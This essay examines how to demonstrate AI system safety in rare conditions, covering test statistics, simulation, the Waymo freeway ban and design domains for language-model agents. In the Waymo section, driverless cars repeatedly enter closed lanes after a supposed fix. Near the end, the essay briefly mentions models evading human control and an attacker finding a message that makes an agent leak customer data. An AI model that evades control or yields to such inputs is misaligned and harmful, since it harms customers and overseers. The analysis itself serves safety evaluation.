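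A weather service can also spend money to avoid losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* explains that AI models need less computing power than physics-based ones. Adding one to an existing physics model is therefore relatively cheap. KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, also lists adding simulated extreme weather to the training data and building hybrids of the two kinds of model.

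The loss of ordinary accuracy tends to be small when the severe conditions form a short, realistic list with enough examples of each, and large when the model has to resist every possible small change. How much loss is acceptable depends on how common the severe conditions are. In the worked example where one hour in 100 is severe, halving the failure rate in severe hours prevents five failures per million hours, so ordinary failures could rise to six times their original number before the total got worse. If only one hour in a million is severe, the same halving justifies an increase of 0.05%.

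Using two programs can avoid much of this loss. In the weather tests by Li and colleagues, the best detector in clear weather was the worst in one mixture of fog and darkness, and vice versa. A car with both could use each where it does better, but it would need more computing power and a reliable way to recognise the fog. Bunzel's comparison offers some support for combining programs. Among 98 robust networks in one test, the one that came closest to the best ordinary accuracy was a mixture of a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

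False alarms and parking in bad weather cause little loss of service when severe conditions are rare and easy to recognise, and when people have another safe way to travel. A company whose detector does badly in fog could reasonably park its cars during fog in a city with two foggy mornings a year, but in a city with a hundred, it would probably do better to pay for a second detector.

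## Whether performance in rare conditions can be shown before use

A company that buys a second detector for its foggy city still has to find out whether the car can now handle fog, preferably before it carries passengers in those conditions. The obvious method is to drive in fog and count the failures. This works well for common, minor failures, but estimating the risk of death in rare weather this way takes an impractical amount of driving.

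### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a fixed chance p of a failure in each mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of n trials with no failures would be less than 5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after such a record is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

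To show a death rate below one per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death. If the claim is about heavy rain, all 300 million miles have to be in heavy rain. If heavy rain makes up 1% of driving, the fleet has to drive 30 billion miles in all, which takes about 140 years at 4 million miles a week.

| Claim | Failure-free miles needed in those conditions | Total fleet miles |
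|---|---|---|
| Under 1 death per 100 million miles, all conditions | 300 million | 300 million |
| The same, in heavy rain (1% of driving) | 300 million | 30 billion |
| Under 4 injury crashes per million miles, in heavy rain | 750,000 | 75 million |

If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises from 300 million miles to about 474 million. But the benchmark for rain could be looser. If human drivers die three times as often per mile in heavy rain as on average, showing that the system matches them there takes 10 billion fleet miles instead of 30 billion. A large fleet could drive the distance in the last row of the table, so a company can learn a good deal about injuries in rain even if it learns almost nothing about deaths.

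*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that showing how reliably driverless cars avoid deaths and injuries would take at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and for some claims hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence, and they called for new test methods and regulations that can adapt.

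Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are now close to the simplest of these figures, but the company collected them while carrying passengers, when the system was already in use. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new software release, unless someone can show that the change made nothing worse.

### One failure in a billion

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

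They also examined the shortcut of recording how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extending the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

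Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and have the versions vote on each output. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli found that no experiment could establish independence at such low rates. They concluded that statistical methods can't quantify reliability at this level, except for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing. A flight control program takes ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't cover it.

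*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation engineers apply numerical failure probability targets, such as 10⁻⁹, to hardware but not to software. For software, the guidelines instead require a more rigorous development process the worse the consequences of an error would be. Such a process can find mistakes in code that people wrote to meet a requirement, but it is harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody wrote the rule that makes the network miss a pedestrian.

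### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulated miles are cheap, but if the simulator copies real traffic faithfully, almost all of them are uneventful, as they are on real roads. Engineers can make dangerous events much more common in the simulator and then correct the results for this, a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose other drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of 100,000, and the car under test hits one in ten of those that do. The true crash rate is then one per million encounters, and a simulator that matches real traffic needs about 50 million encounters to produce 50 crashes. If the simulated drivers cut in half the time, about 1,000 encounters produce the same number. Cut-ins are then 50,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. The 50 crashes therefore count as 0.001 crashes in 1,000 encounters, which is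 again one per million.

The weight is the event's probability on real roads divided by its probability in the simulator. The estimate is right on average as long as the simulator can produce every event that could cause a crash on real roads.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the cars around the vehicle being tested to choose when to do something dangerous. The training used only the moments when a crash was a real possibility, under 1% of the total. On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million, and the two estimates agreed within that precision. The team then tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. The method needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary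 testing would have taken more than 20 million on each.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The study ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town and estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. It also found a fault that a tester would be unlikely to think of. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

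These results depend on having the right probabilities for real roads. Liu and colleagues checked theirs by running simulated human drivers through the town. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. But the tests assumed daylight and sunny or cloudy weather, and they gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles, so they didn't test its perception software. Feng and colleagues left out weather too, though they think it could be added with enough data. These studies therefore speed up the test of how a car reacts to bad drivers, but they don't test whether it can detect anything in fog.

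To add fog to the simulator, someone would have to find out how often people cut in, brake late or step into the road in fog. If drivers cut in ten times as often in fog as they do in the simulator, its estimate of the resulting crashes will be ten times too low. Running the simulator longer would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Finding a failure takes less knowledge than estimating how often it happens, because engineers can examine the failure itself. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary simulation had found none.

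The probabilities are also easier to get when the randomness comes from the AI itself. Some models choose each step of their output at random, using probabilities that they calculate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used those probabilities to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare output. For outputs rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. It estimates how often a model does something rare in a given situation, but how often that situation arises has to be estimated separately.

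### Covering the design domain with tests

Developers can also give up on estimating a rate and aim to test every kind of condition at least once. EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole ODD but doesn't specify how to measure this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, proposed a method and tried it on VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It works like this:

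1. Merge closely related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain. (VerticalCAS has too few variables to need this.)
2. Use physics to remove combinations that can't lead to a collision. At 3,200 feet a minute, an aircraft can climb about 530 feet in ten seconds. If a gap of 100 feet counts as a near miss, an aircraft that is ten seconds away and more than about 630 feet above or below poses no danger.
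3. Divide each remaining variable into ranges, which turns the ODD into a finite number of cells.
4. Check which cells the existing tests have reached, and turn the empty ones into new tests.

VerticalCAS has five variables, which give 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced these to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and ignoring the system's previous instruction, and then to 76,416 by removing the harmless combinations. The 1.97 million rows of data they checked from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6%.

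The low figure shows that the amount of test data is a poor guide to how much of the domain it covers. It is no criticism of the system, because those simulations weren't designed for coverage. Most of the reduction, though, came from the two simplifications, so a developer could fill all 76,416 cells without learning anything about how the system handles a climbing intruder.

The method also assumes that one test can represent a whole cell. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a filled cell shows only that somebody tested there, not that the system behaves correctly throughout the cell. One test may be a fair guide to similar inputs for a controller with a few smooth inputs. It is a much weaker guide for a network that reads camera images, because a change too small for a person to notice can reverse the network's output.

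Cars have more conditions to cover. Twelve conditions with five levels each make about 244 million combinations. Testing every pair of levels takes far fewer tests, because there are only 1,650 pairs and each test covers 66 of them. But a set of tests can include every pair and still miss a failure that needs fog, darkness and a wet road together. Christensen and colleagues point out that operational design domains (ODDs) for complex systems are often incomplete, so even full coverage may leave out a condition that matters.

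EASA also wants test data to be representative, with conditions in the proportions the developer expects in service. A follow-up from the same group, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), shows that data can meet the completeness requirement without being representative. The altitude differences in its data filled about 90% of the ranges but bunched within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread out to 2,800 feet. A developer needs representative data to estimate average performance, while complete coverage helps in looking for the worst case.

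### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces the single test in each cell with a mathematical proof about every point in it. For example, a network with one neuron might have the output y = 3 − max(0, x − 1) and be required to keep y above 0.5 for every x from 0 to 3. When x is 1 or less, the neuron outputs 0 and y is 3. When x is greater than 1, y is 4 − x, which reaches its lowest value, 1, at x = 3. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, so the network meets the requirement.

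With 300 such neurons there can be up to 2^300 cases, far too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids splitting most neurons into separate cases. They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype had 45 networks of 300 neurons, each taking five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. They proved that nearly all of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. The program also found inputs that broke some other requirements.

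Those proofs covered single pieces of advice. In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer extended the method to whole encounters by following every path that two aircraft could take under the networks' advice. They proved that some small networks of this kind were safe as long as the aircraft moved within assumed limits. When they loosened those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

Later tools can handle much larger networks, but for images they usually prove something narrower, such as that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. Stefani and colleagues describe formal methods as exact but often unable to scale to deep networks. Even a much faster tool would need a precise statement of what to prove. An engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" with five numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show a pedestrian in fog.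 For a driverless car, formal verification is therefore more useful for the simple braking controller that takes over in an emergency than for the system that has to detect it.

### Setting a target that a model can meet

A learned model may not need to be nearly perfect if the system around it can tolerate some mistakes. Pai shows how to calculate a model's allowable error rate, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Because pilots also look out for the signs, the target is fairly lenient, and the component that contains the model may miss a sign in up to one in every 5,000 taxi operations.

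The component looks at 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six, so it fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If the model misses 10% of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of failure is about 1 in 20,000, well within the target. The model can miss up to about 12.4% of images and the component will still meet the target. Testers can estimate an error rate of that size to the required precision with 26,393 independent images, so an ordinary test can check a target that seemed to require near-perfection.

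This calculation depends mainly on the assumption that misses are independent, which is false for consecutive images of the same sign. Suppose that in one taxi operation out of 1,000, fog makes the model miss every image. Its overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.1%, but the component misses a sign about once in 1,000 operations, five times as often as the target allows.

Pai recognises the problem and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying it. Testers have to use real sequences of images and count how often the whole component fails. That is sensible, but the rule of three applies to these tests too. Showing fewer than one missed sign in 5,000 operations takes about 15,000 operations without a miss, and for a claim about fog, all 15,000 have to be in fog.

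### Conservative design or evidence from service

Some engineers conclude that if nobody can demonstrate safety in rare conditions, the design has to assume the worst about them. On this view, a self-driving car should slow down in fog, carry a different kind of sensor or stay parked, even if its developers believe its detector works there. Others usually reply that a company can start with a few cars, watch them closely and add more as the evidence comes in.

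By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate per mile is below some limit takes roughly 3 divided by that limit, in miles. Over that distance, a system exactly at the limit would have three failures on average, however strict the limit is, and a safer system would have fewer. Whether such testing is acceptable therefore depends on whether society can tolerate a few failures, as it probably can with scraped bumpers but not with reactor meltdowns.

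Starting small also exposes a bad system early. If the limit is four injury crashes per million rainy miles and the cars are ten times worse, the first injury crash comes after about 25,000 rainy miles on average. Before then, engineers can use simulation and test tracks to remove the faults that are easy to find, and a supervising driver can prevent some of the harm.

How quickly a fleet can demonstrate its performance in severe conditions depends on how rare those conditions are. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million hours a year and the company wants to show fewer than one failure per 1,000 severe hours. This takes 3,000 severe hours without a failure. The fleet collects them in 11 days if one hour in 100 is severe, but needs 300 years if one hour in a million is. For conditions that rare, the company can't rely on learning from operation, and the case for conservative design is strong.

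Even the 11-day figure is too optimistic. A thousand cars can collect 3,000 hours in one three-hour storm, but those hours share the same rain, wind and flooded streets, so they are much weaker evidence about the next storm than about that one. A small fleet also can't reveal failures that depend on fleet size. For example, ten taxis in a power cut would never have overloaded Waymo's remote assistance staff.

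Conservative design also needs evidence, but that evidence is often easier to get. Testers can measure a car's stopping distance on a wet track without knowing how often people step out in front of it. They can't determine from this how much caution is enough, and keeping the fleet parked provides no evidence about that either.

A regulator could combine the two by starting with strict limits and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. A fleet might begin at 30 km/h in light rain and be barred from heavy rain. After a set number of separate storms without an injury, the company could apply to drive faster or in heavier rain. A major software change would move it back a stage. This would fit the adaptive regulation that Kalra and Paddock recommended. Restrictions on conditions that occur in only one hour in a million would stay in place.

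## Whether a good overall record outweighs failures in one kind of condition

In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. On city streets, the same cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The DMV imposed the ban despite that overall record, which Waymo has cited in earlier disputes.

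### A year on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. From early April 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents, some in lanes with active work. The incidents happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

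In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars through a software update to make them avoid construction zones. This was its second recall in just over a month, after one for flooded roads. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars were returning to freeways by 29 July.

The incidents continued, with eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back everyone behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass on the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down,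 according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling its freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Rides on city streets continued.

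*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD).

Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. On 30 November Rivers reported that this recall still had no final remedy and that Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways until it did. The other concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo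 had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

### What the overall record can support

The argument for relying on the overall record is that if driverless cars hurt fewer people in total, taking them off a road may put riders back into more dangerous vehicles. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that people get into a driverless car expecting it to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. A regulator who banned every system with a known weakness would also have to ban human drivers.

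Whether the freeway ban makes people safer depends on how riders travel instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trip is 10 miles by freeway or 12 by city streets, that human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and that half of the riders now drive themselves on the freeway while the other half take Waymo on city streets. Waymo's actual rate on city streets is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The riders who drive themselves would have 10 injury crashes per million trips and those who stay with Waymo would have about 8, for an average of 9. The ban would therefore reduce injury crashes only if Waymo's cars had more than 0.9 per million miles on freeways.

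We can't tell from the published record which side of that line they are on, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Good performance on city streets is some reason to expect good performance on freeways, since the cars use the same sensors and much of the same software. But freeway speeds are higher, and people working on foot may be a few feet from traffic. The service also keeps changing. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that, as Waymo spread to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

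So the 82% figure is a strong reason to let the cars keep driving on city streets, which California did, but only a weak one to let them back on freeways.

### The risk to road workers

Even if freeway robotaxis reduced injuries overall, the people they put at risk might not be the people they protect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million people in a region travel by freeway, 2,000 people repair the freeways, and robotaxis replace some of the human drivers.

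| | Freeway travellers | Road workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Injuries a year before robotaxis | 250 | 10 |
| Injuries a year with robotaxis | 200 | 12 |
| Change in each person's yearly risk | Down by 1 in 20,000 | Up by 1 in 1,000 |

Total injuries fall from 260 to 212, so someone who cares only about the total should welcome the robotaxis. But each road worker's risk rises by 20 times as much as each traveller's falls. The workers didn't choose this risk, and unlike passengers, who can decline to ride in a driverless car, they can't control which cars drive past them.

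Hansson, whose lifeboat example supported safety margins, has also argued against judging risks by the total alone. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The workers in the freeway example probably travel by freeway too, but the 1 in 20,000 benefit they get is far too small to make up for the added risk at work. The company could change that, for example by paying for crash barriers around the work sites, if the barriers prevented more than two injuries a year.

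In the real dispute, nobody has shown that the risk to workers went up. Human drivers enter work zones too, and about 900 people a year died in US work-zone crashes in the early 2020s, nearly all of them in crashes with a human driver. If Waymo's cars enter fewer closures than the drivers they replace, workers also benefit and the two groups' interests no longer conflict.

The absence of collisions is only mildly reassuring. Rivers's figures add up to eleven closed-lane incidents since 1 October. If each had a one in ten chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of no collisions in all eleven. The clean record is compatible with a collision risk as high as one in four per incident. The true risk may be tiny, but eleven incidents are too few to establish that.

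### A known fault in every car

By November Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with closed lanes, because it had recalled its fleet five months earlier for driving into construction zones. It had also updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights on. In November 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo reported that the fix was in place.

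A failure after a fix is worse evidence than a first failure, because it also casts doubt on how the company checks its fixes. The June update may still have had some effect. There were more than a dozen incidents in roughly six weeks before the May pause, and eleven in just under six weeks from 1 October. The counts are similar, but Waymo hasn't published how far its cars drove on freeways in either period. If they drove three times as far in the autumn, the incident rate fell by about two thirds. The two recalls may also involve different faults with the same result, since the June filing concerned missed signs at closed ramps and the November one concerns cars that enter a closed lane and continue along it.

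Every car in the fleet also has the same fault. If 100 cars pass each of 100 closures and every driver has an independent 1% chance of going through the cones, about one car enters each closure. If the cars instead share software that misreads one closure in 100 but handles the rest perfectly, all 100 cars may enter the same one. Both cases average 100 incursions in 10,000 passes, but in the second a single crew faces all of them. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered one closure, which fits this pattern, though human drivers also follow each other into the wrong lane.

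Shared software also has an advantage, because a working fix reaches every car. Waymo finished the update for hand signals nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. No regulator could retrain several thousand human drivers that fast. This advantage depends on the fix working, which is in doubt for closed lanes.

The DMV had good reason to ban all freeway driving until the company could justify a narrower restriction. The ban is a blunt response to a fault that appears only near closures, but one fix had already fallen short, and the narrower measures available would have left a gap. Several of the spring incidents involved construction that crews had planned in advance, so the company could have put those closures on its maps, much as Drive Pilot's map includes tunnels. In emergencies, local officials in California can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter and that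 any already inside must leave, as Sierra Daily News reports. Neither measure covers a traffic break, which starts without notice and moves along the road.

### Emergency braking in the dark

Automatic emergency braking is a comparison with better data. It brakes when its sensors detect that the car is about to hit something, while a person does the rest of the driving. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS, the insurers' research group, studied nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). She found that cars whose systems could detect pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without them.

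The benefit was 32% in daylight and 33% in darkness or twilight on roads with street lighting, but Cicchino found no clear benefit on unlit roads. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed, because relatively few of the crashes happened there.

The overall figure of 27% doesn't show this gap, and it also depends on what is counted, such as crashes or deaths. The shares below are invented, but they roughly reproduce Cicchino's overall result. In the last column, the system is assumed to prevent the same percentage of deaths as of crashes.

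| | Crashes prevented | Share of all pedestrian crashes | Share of all pedestrian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% | 60% | 25% |
| Dark, with street lights | 33% | 25% | 35% |
| Dark, without street lights | None | 15% | 40% |
| Reduction over all conditions | | 27% | 20% |

In the United States, about three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen after dark, when drivers notice people late. An average weighted by deaths therefore gives more weight to darkness, the condition in which the system helps least.

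The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, responded in 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake for pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight. In the tests, the car approaches a dummy at set speeds, some as high as about 40 mph, and must not touch it. These tests are a small design basis, so good results in daylight can't make up for a failure in the dark.

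The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the US market, objected mainly to the rule's requirement that a car traveling at up to 62 mph avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead. It called this practically impossible with available technology. It also predicted higher prices and sudden braking that drivers behind wouldn't expect, which is the false-alarm problem again. NHTSA kept the main requirements, and in January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. As issued, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029, so in late 2026 no new car has to meet it yet.

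NHTSA didn't have to give up the overall benefit of automatic braking to address its failures in the dark. A system that fails to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road leaves that person no worse off than if the car had no such system, unless the driver has come to rely on it. Carmakers could therefore keep selling the existing systems while they improved them. A driverless car that enters a closed lane, however, can create a new danger to workers, so it is much harder to justify keeping such cars in service for several years while a better version is developed.

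### What the law requires

Neither American nor British law treats a good average as a complete defence. A US manufacturer has to recall vehicles with a safety defect however well they perform otherwise, so a carmaker with an excellent crash record would still have to fix brakes that failed in the cold. The DMV's order is similar in that it is based on a hazard in one setting and leaves the rest of the permit in place.

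Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and they should make the roads safer overall than they would be without them. The first aim sets a higher bar than the average driver, whose record includes crashes caused by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The second concerns total harm, and a company could use a comparison like Waymo's to argue that its vehicles meet it.

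A careful and competent driver doesn't go round a police car that is holding back traffic. A system that does so could make the roads safer on average and still fall short of that standard in this situation. But the standard's "level of safety" could mean either the outcome over a whole year or the handling of each situation, and the safety principles will have to specify which.

British law already applies a similar standard to people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and a court must consider any circumstances the driver is shown to have known about. A driver who knew that a lane was closed would have less of an excuse for entering it. By analogy, a company would have less of an excuse if its cars entered closed lanes after it had recalled them for that problem.

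A lawful ban can still increase total injuries if enough riders switch to more dangerous cars. Someone who follows Hansson might still defend the ban because it stops a company from imposing extra risk on road workers, while someone who counts only total injuries would oppose it. More data wouldn't end that disagreement, but it could show whether the workers' and travellers' interests conflict.

### Counting by closure

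Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. At half a million rides a week, eleven incidents from 1 October to 9 November is about one in 260,000 rides. But most rides never go near a freeway closure. If one ride in 1,000 passed a closure, the cars entered about one of every 260 closures they passed. If one ride in 50 did, they entered about one in 5,200, a rate that a worker behind the cones might accept, though the first would alarm them.

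To settle the statistical question, a regulator would need:

- the number of closures that the cars passed and the number they entered, for each version of the software
- the same two numbers for human drivers on the same roads
- the speed of each car that entered and its distance from the nearest worker
- injury crashes per freeway mile, for the cars and for human drivers
- how riders travel when they can't take a freeway robotaxi

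Closures are common enough that a company could collect some of this evidence quickly. Suppose human drivers enter one closure for every 10,000 they pass, and a company wants to show that its cars do better. By the rule of three, the cars would have to pass 30,000 closures without entering one. If one in 100 of Waymo's half a million weekly rides passed a closure, the fleet would pass that many in six weeks. Estimating worker deaths directly would take far longer, so counting incursions is a much better way to learn whether a fix works.

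The suspension makes this evidence harder to collect. If a few test cars with specialists at the wheel passed only 100 closures a week, collecting it would take nearly six years. Engineers can add closures on a test track, as NHTSA does with dummies in the dark, and vary the cones, signs and lighting. Track tests can show that the cars still enter some closures, but a clean result is weaker evidence, because real crews will set out cones in ways nobody thought to test. The company will probably have to return to freeways in stages, perhaps with specialists on board near active work, and publish the number of closures passed and entered at each stage.

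## Whether general-purpose AI can have a design domain at all

A driverless taxi can have an operational design domain (ODD) because its makers know roughly where it will drive. The makers of a language model, a program that responds to written requests, know much less about where it will be used. They sell the same model to hospitals, banks and teenagers doing homework. Many customers also run it as an agent, which can use software tools to send emails, edit files or make payments.

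*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" work assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. "Upstream" work examines a model apart from any one use, for example to find out whether it could evade human control. An operational design domain (ODD) is a downstream tool, so it seems to require a specific use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

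### One domain for each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed defining an operational design domain (ODD) for each use of a model, instead of for the model itself. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf thinks AI assessors likewise should not wait until they can evaluate a general model on every conceivable task.

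An assessor first names the application, then works through four more categories: the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets such as data or money. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The developer adds safeguards and the assessor scores the hazard again, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Khlaaf's worked example is a program that looks for skin cancer in pictures:

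| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Human health |
| Hazard | The training data don't properly represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Someone uses the program on non-white skin |
| People involved | End user |
| Part of the system | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The program misses a cancer or calls it benign |
| Risk score | 2B (critical and probable) |

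The developer can use the entry to decide what to do next, either collecting more pictures of darker skin or keeping the program away from patients with darker skin until those pictures have been collected. But the likelihood rating of B is a judgement, and Khlaaf calls estimating such likelihoods an open problem and does not address it.

A skin cancer classifier also has only one use, so the example doesn't cover the harder case of a general-purpose system. Suppose a hospital deploys a general chatbot to explain appointment letters. Sooner or later a patient will send it a photograph of a mole. The assessor can list that as a hazard, but writing "appointment letters" in the application field doesn't prevent it.

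Recent proposals for agents therefore require the system to recognise when a task is outside its domain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists 52 candidate uses in nine lines of business and proposes that an agent should halt, refuse or pass the matter on when a task falls outside its assessed use. For instance, an agent approved for market research should refuse any task involving margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more collateral.

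*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies an operational design domain (ODD) to a care robot directed by a language model. Like a car's ODD, it covers the layout of the surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the time and the occupancy. It also covers who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends the robot to three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim but still within the ODD, so the robot may go there slowly.

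This check is the second of three. The first compares the model's plan with the caregiver's instructions and the house rules, and the third limits speed and force while the robot moves. If each check works 99% of the time (an invented figure), their failures add up to at most 3%, so all three work at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues propose this design but report no trial of it. They acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these percentages properly for language-model agents, and that the percentages would have to be measured again for each new version of the model.

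### Why text is harder to list than weather

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings in which developers typically can't anticipate and test every use. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. An agent that takes ten steps, with 30 tools available at each, can follow about 590 trillion sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

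A design domain can cover endlessly many rainfall values because they have an order, so a car that copes with 10 mm an hour will probably cope with 9. But instructions to an AI can differ by one word and mean opposite things, as do "Pay the invoice if the manager approves" and "Pay the invoice unless the manager approves". A good result on one is therefore little evidence about the other. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken gradually as a system moves away from its tested conditions, and they acknowledge that this requires a measure of distance between meanings, which doesn't yet exist for language models.

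Attackers also look for weaknesses, unlike weather, so average-case performance can badly understate the danger. If one message in a million makes an agent hand over customer data, ordinary customers will almost never send it, but a thief who finds it can send it every time.

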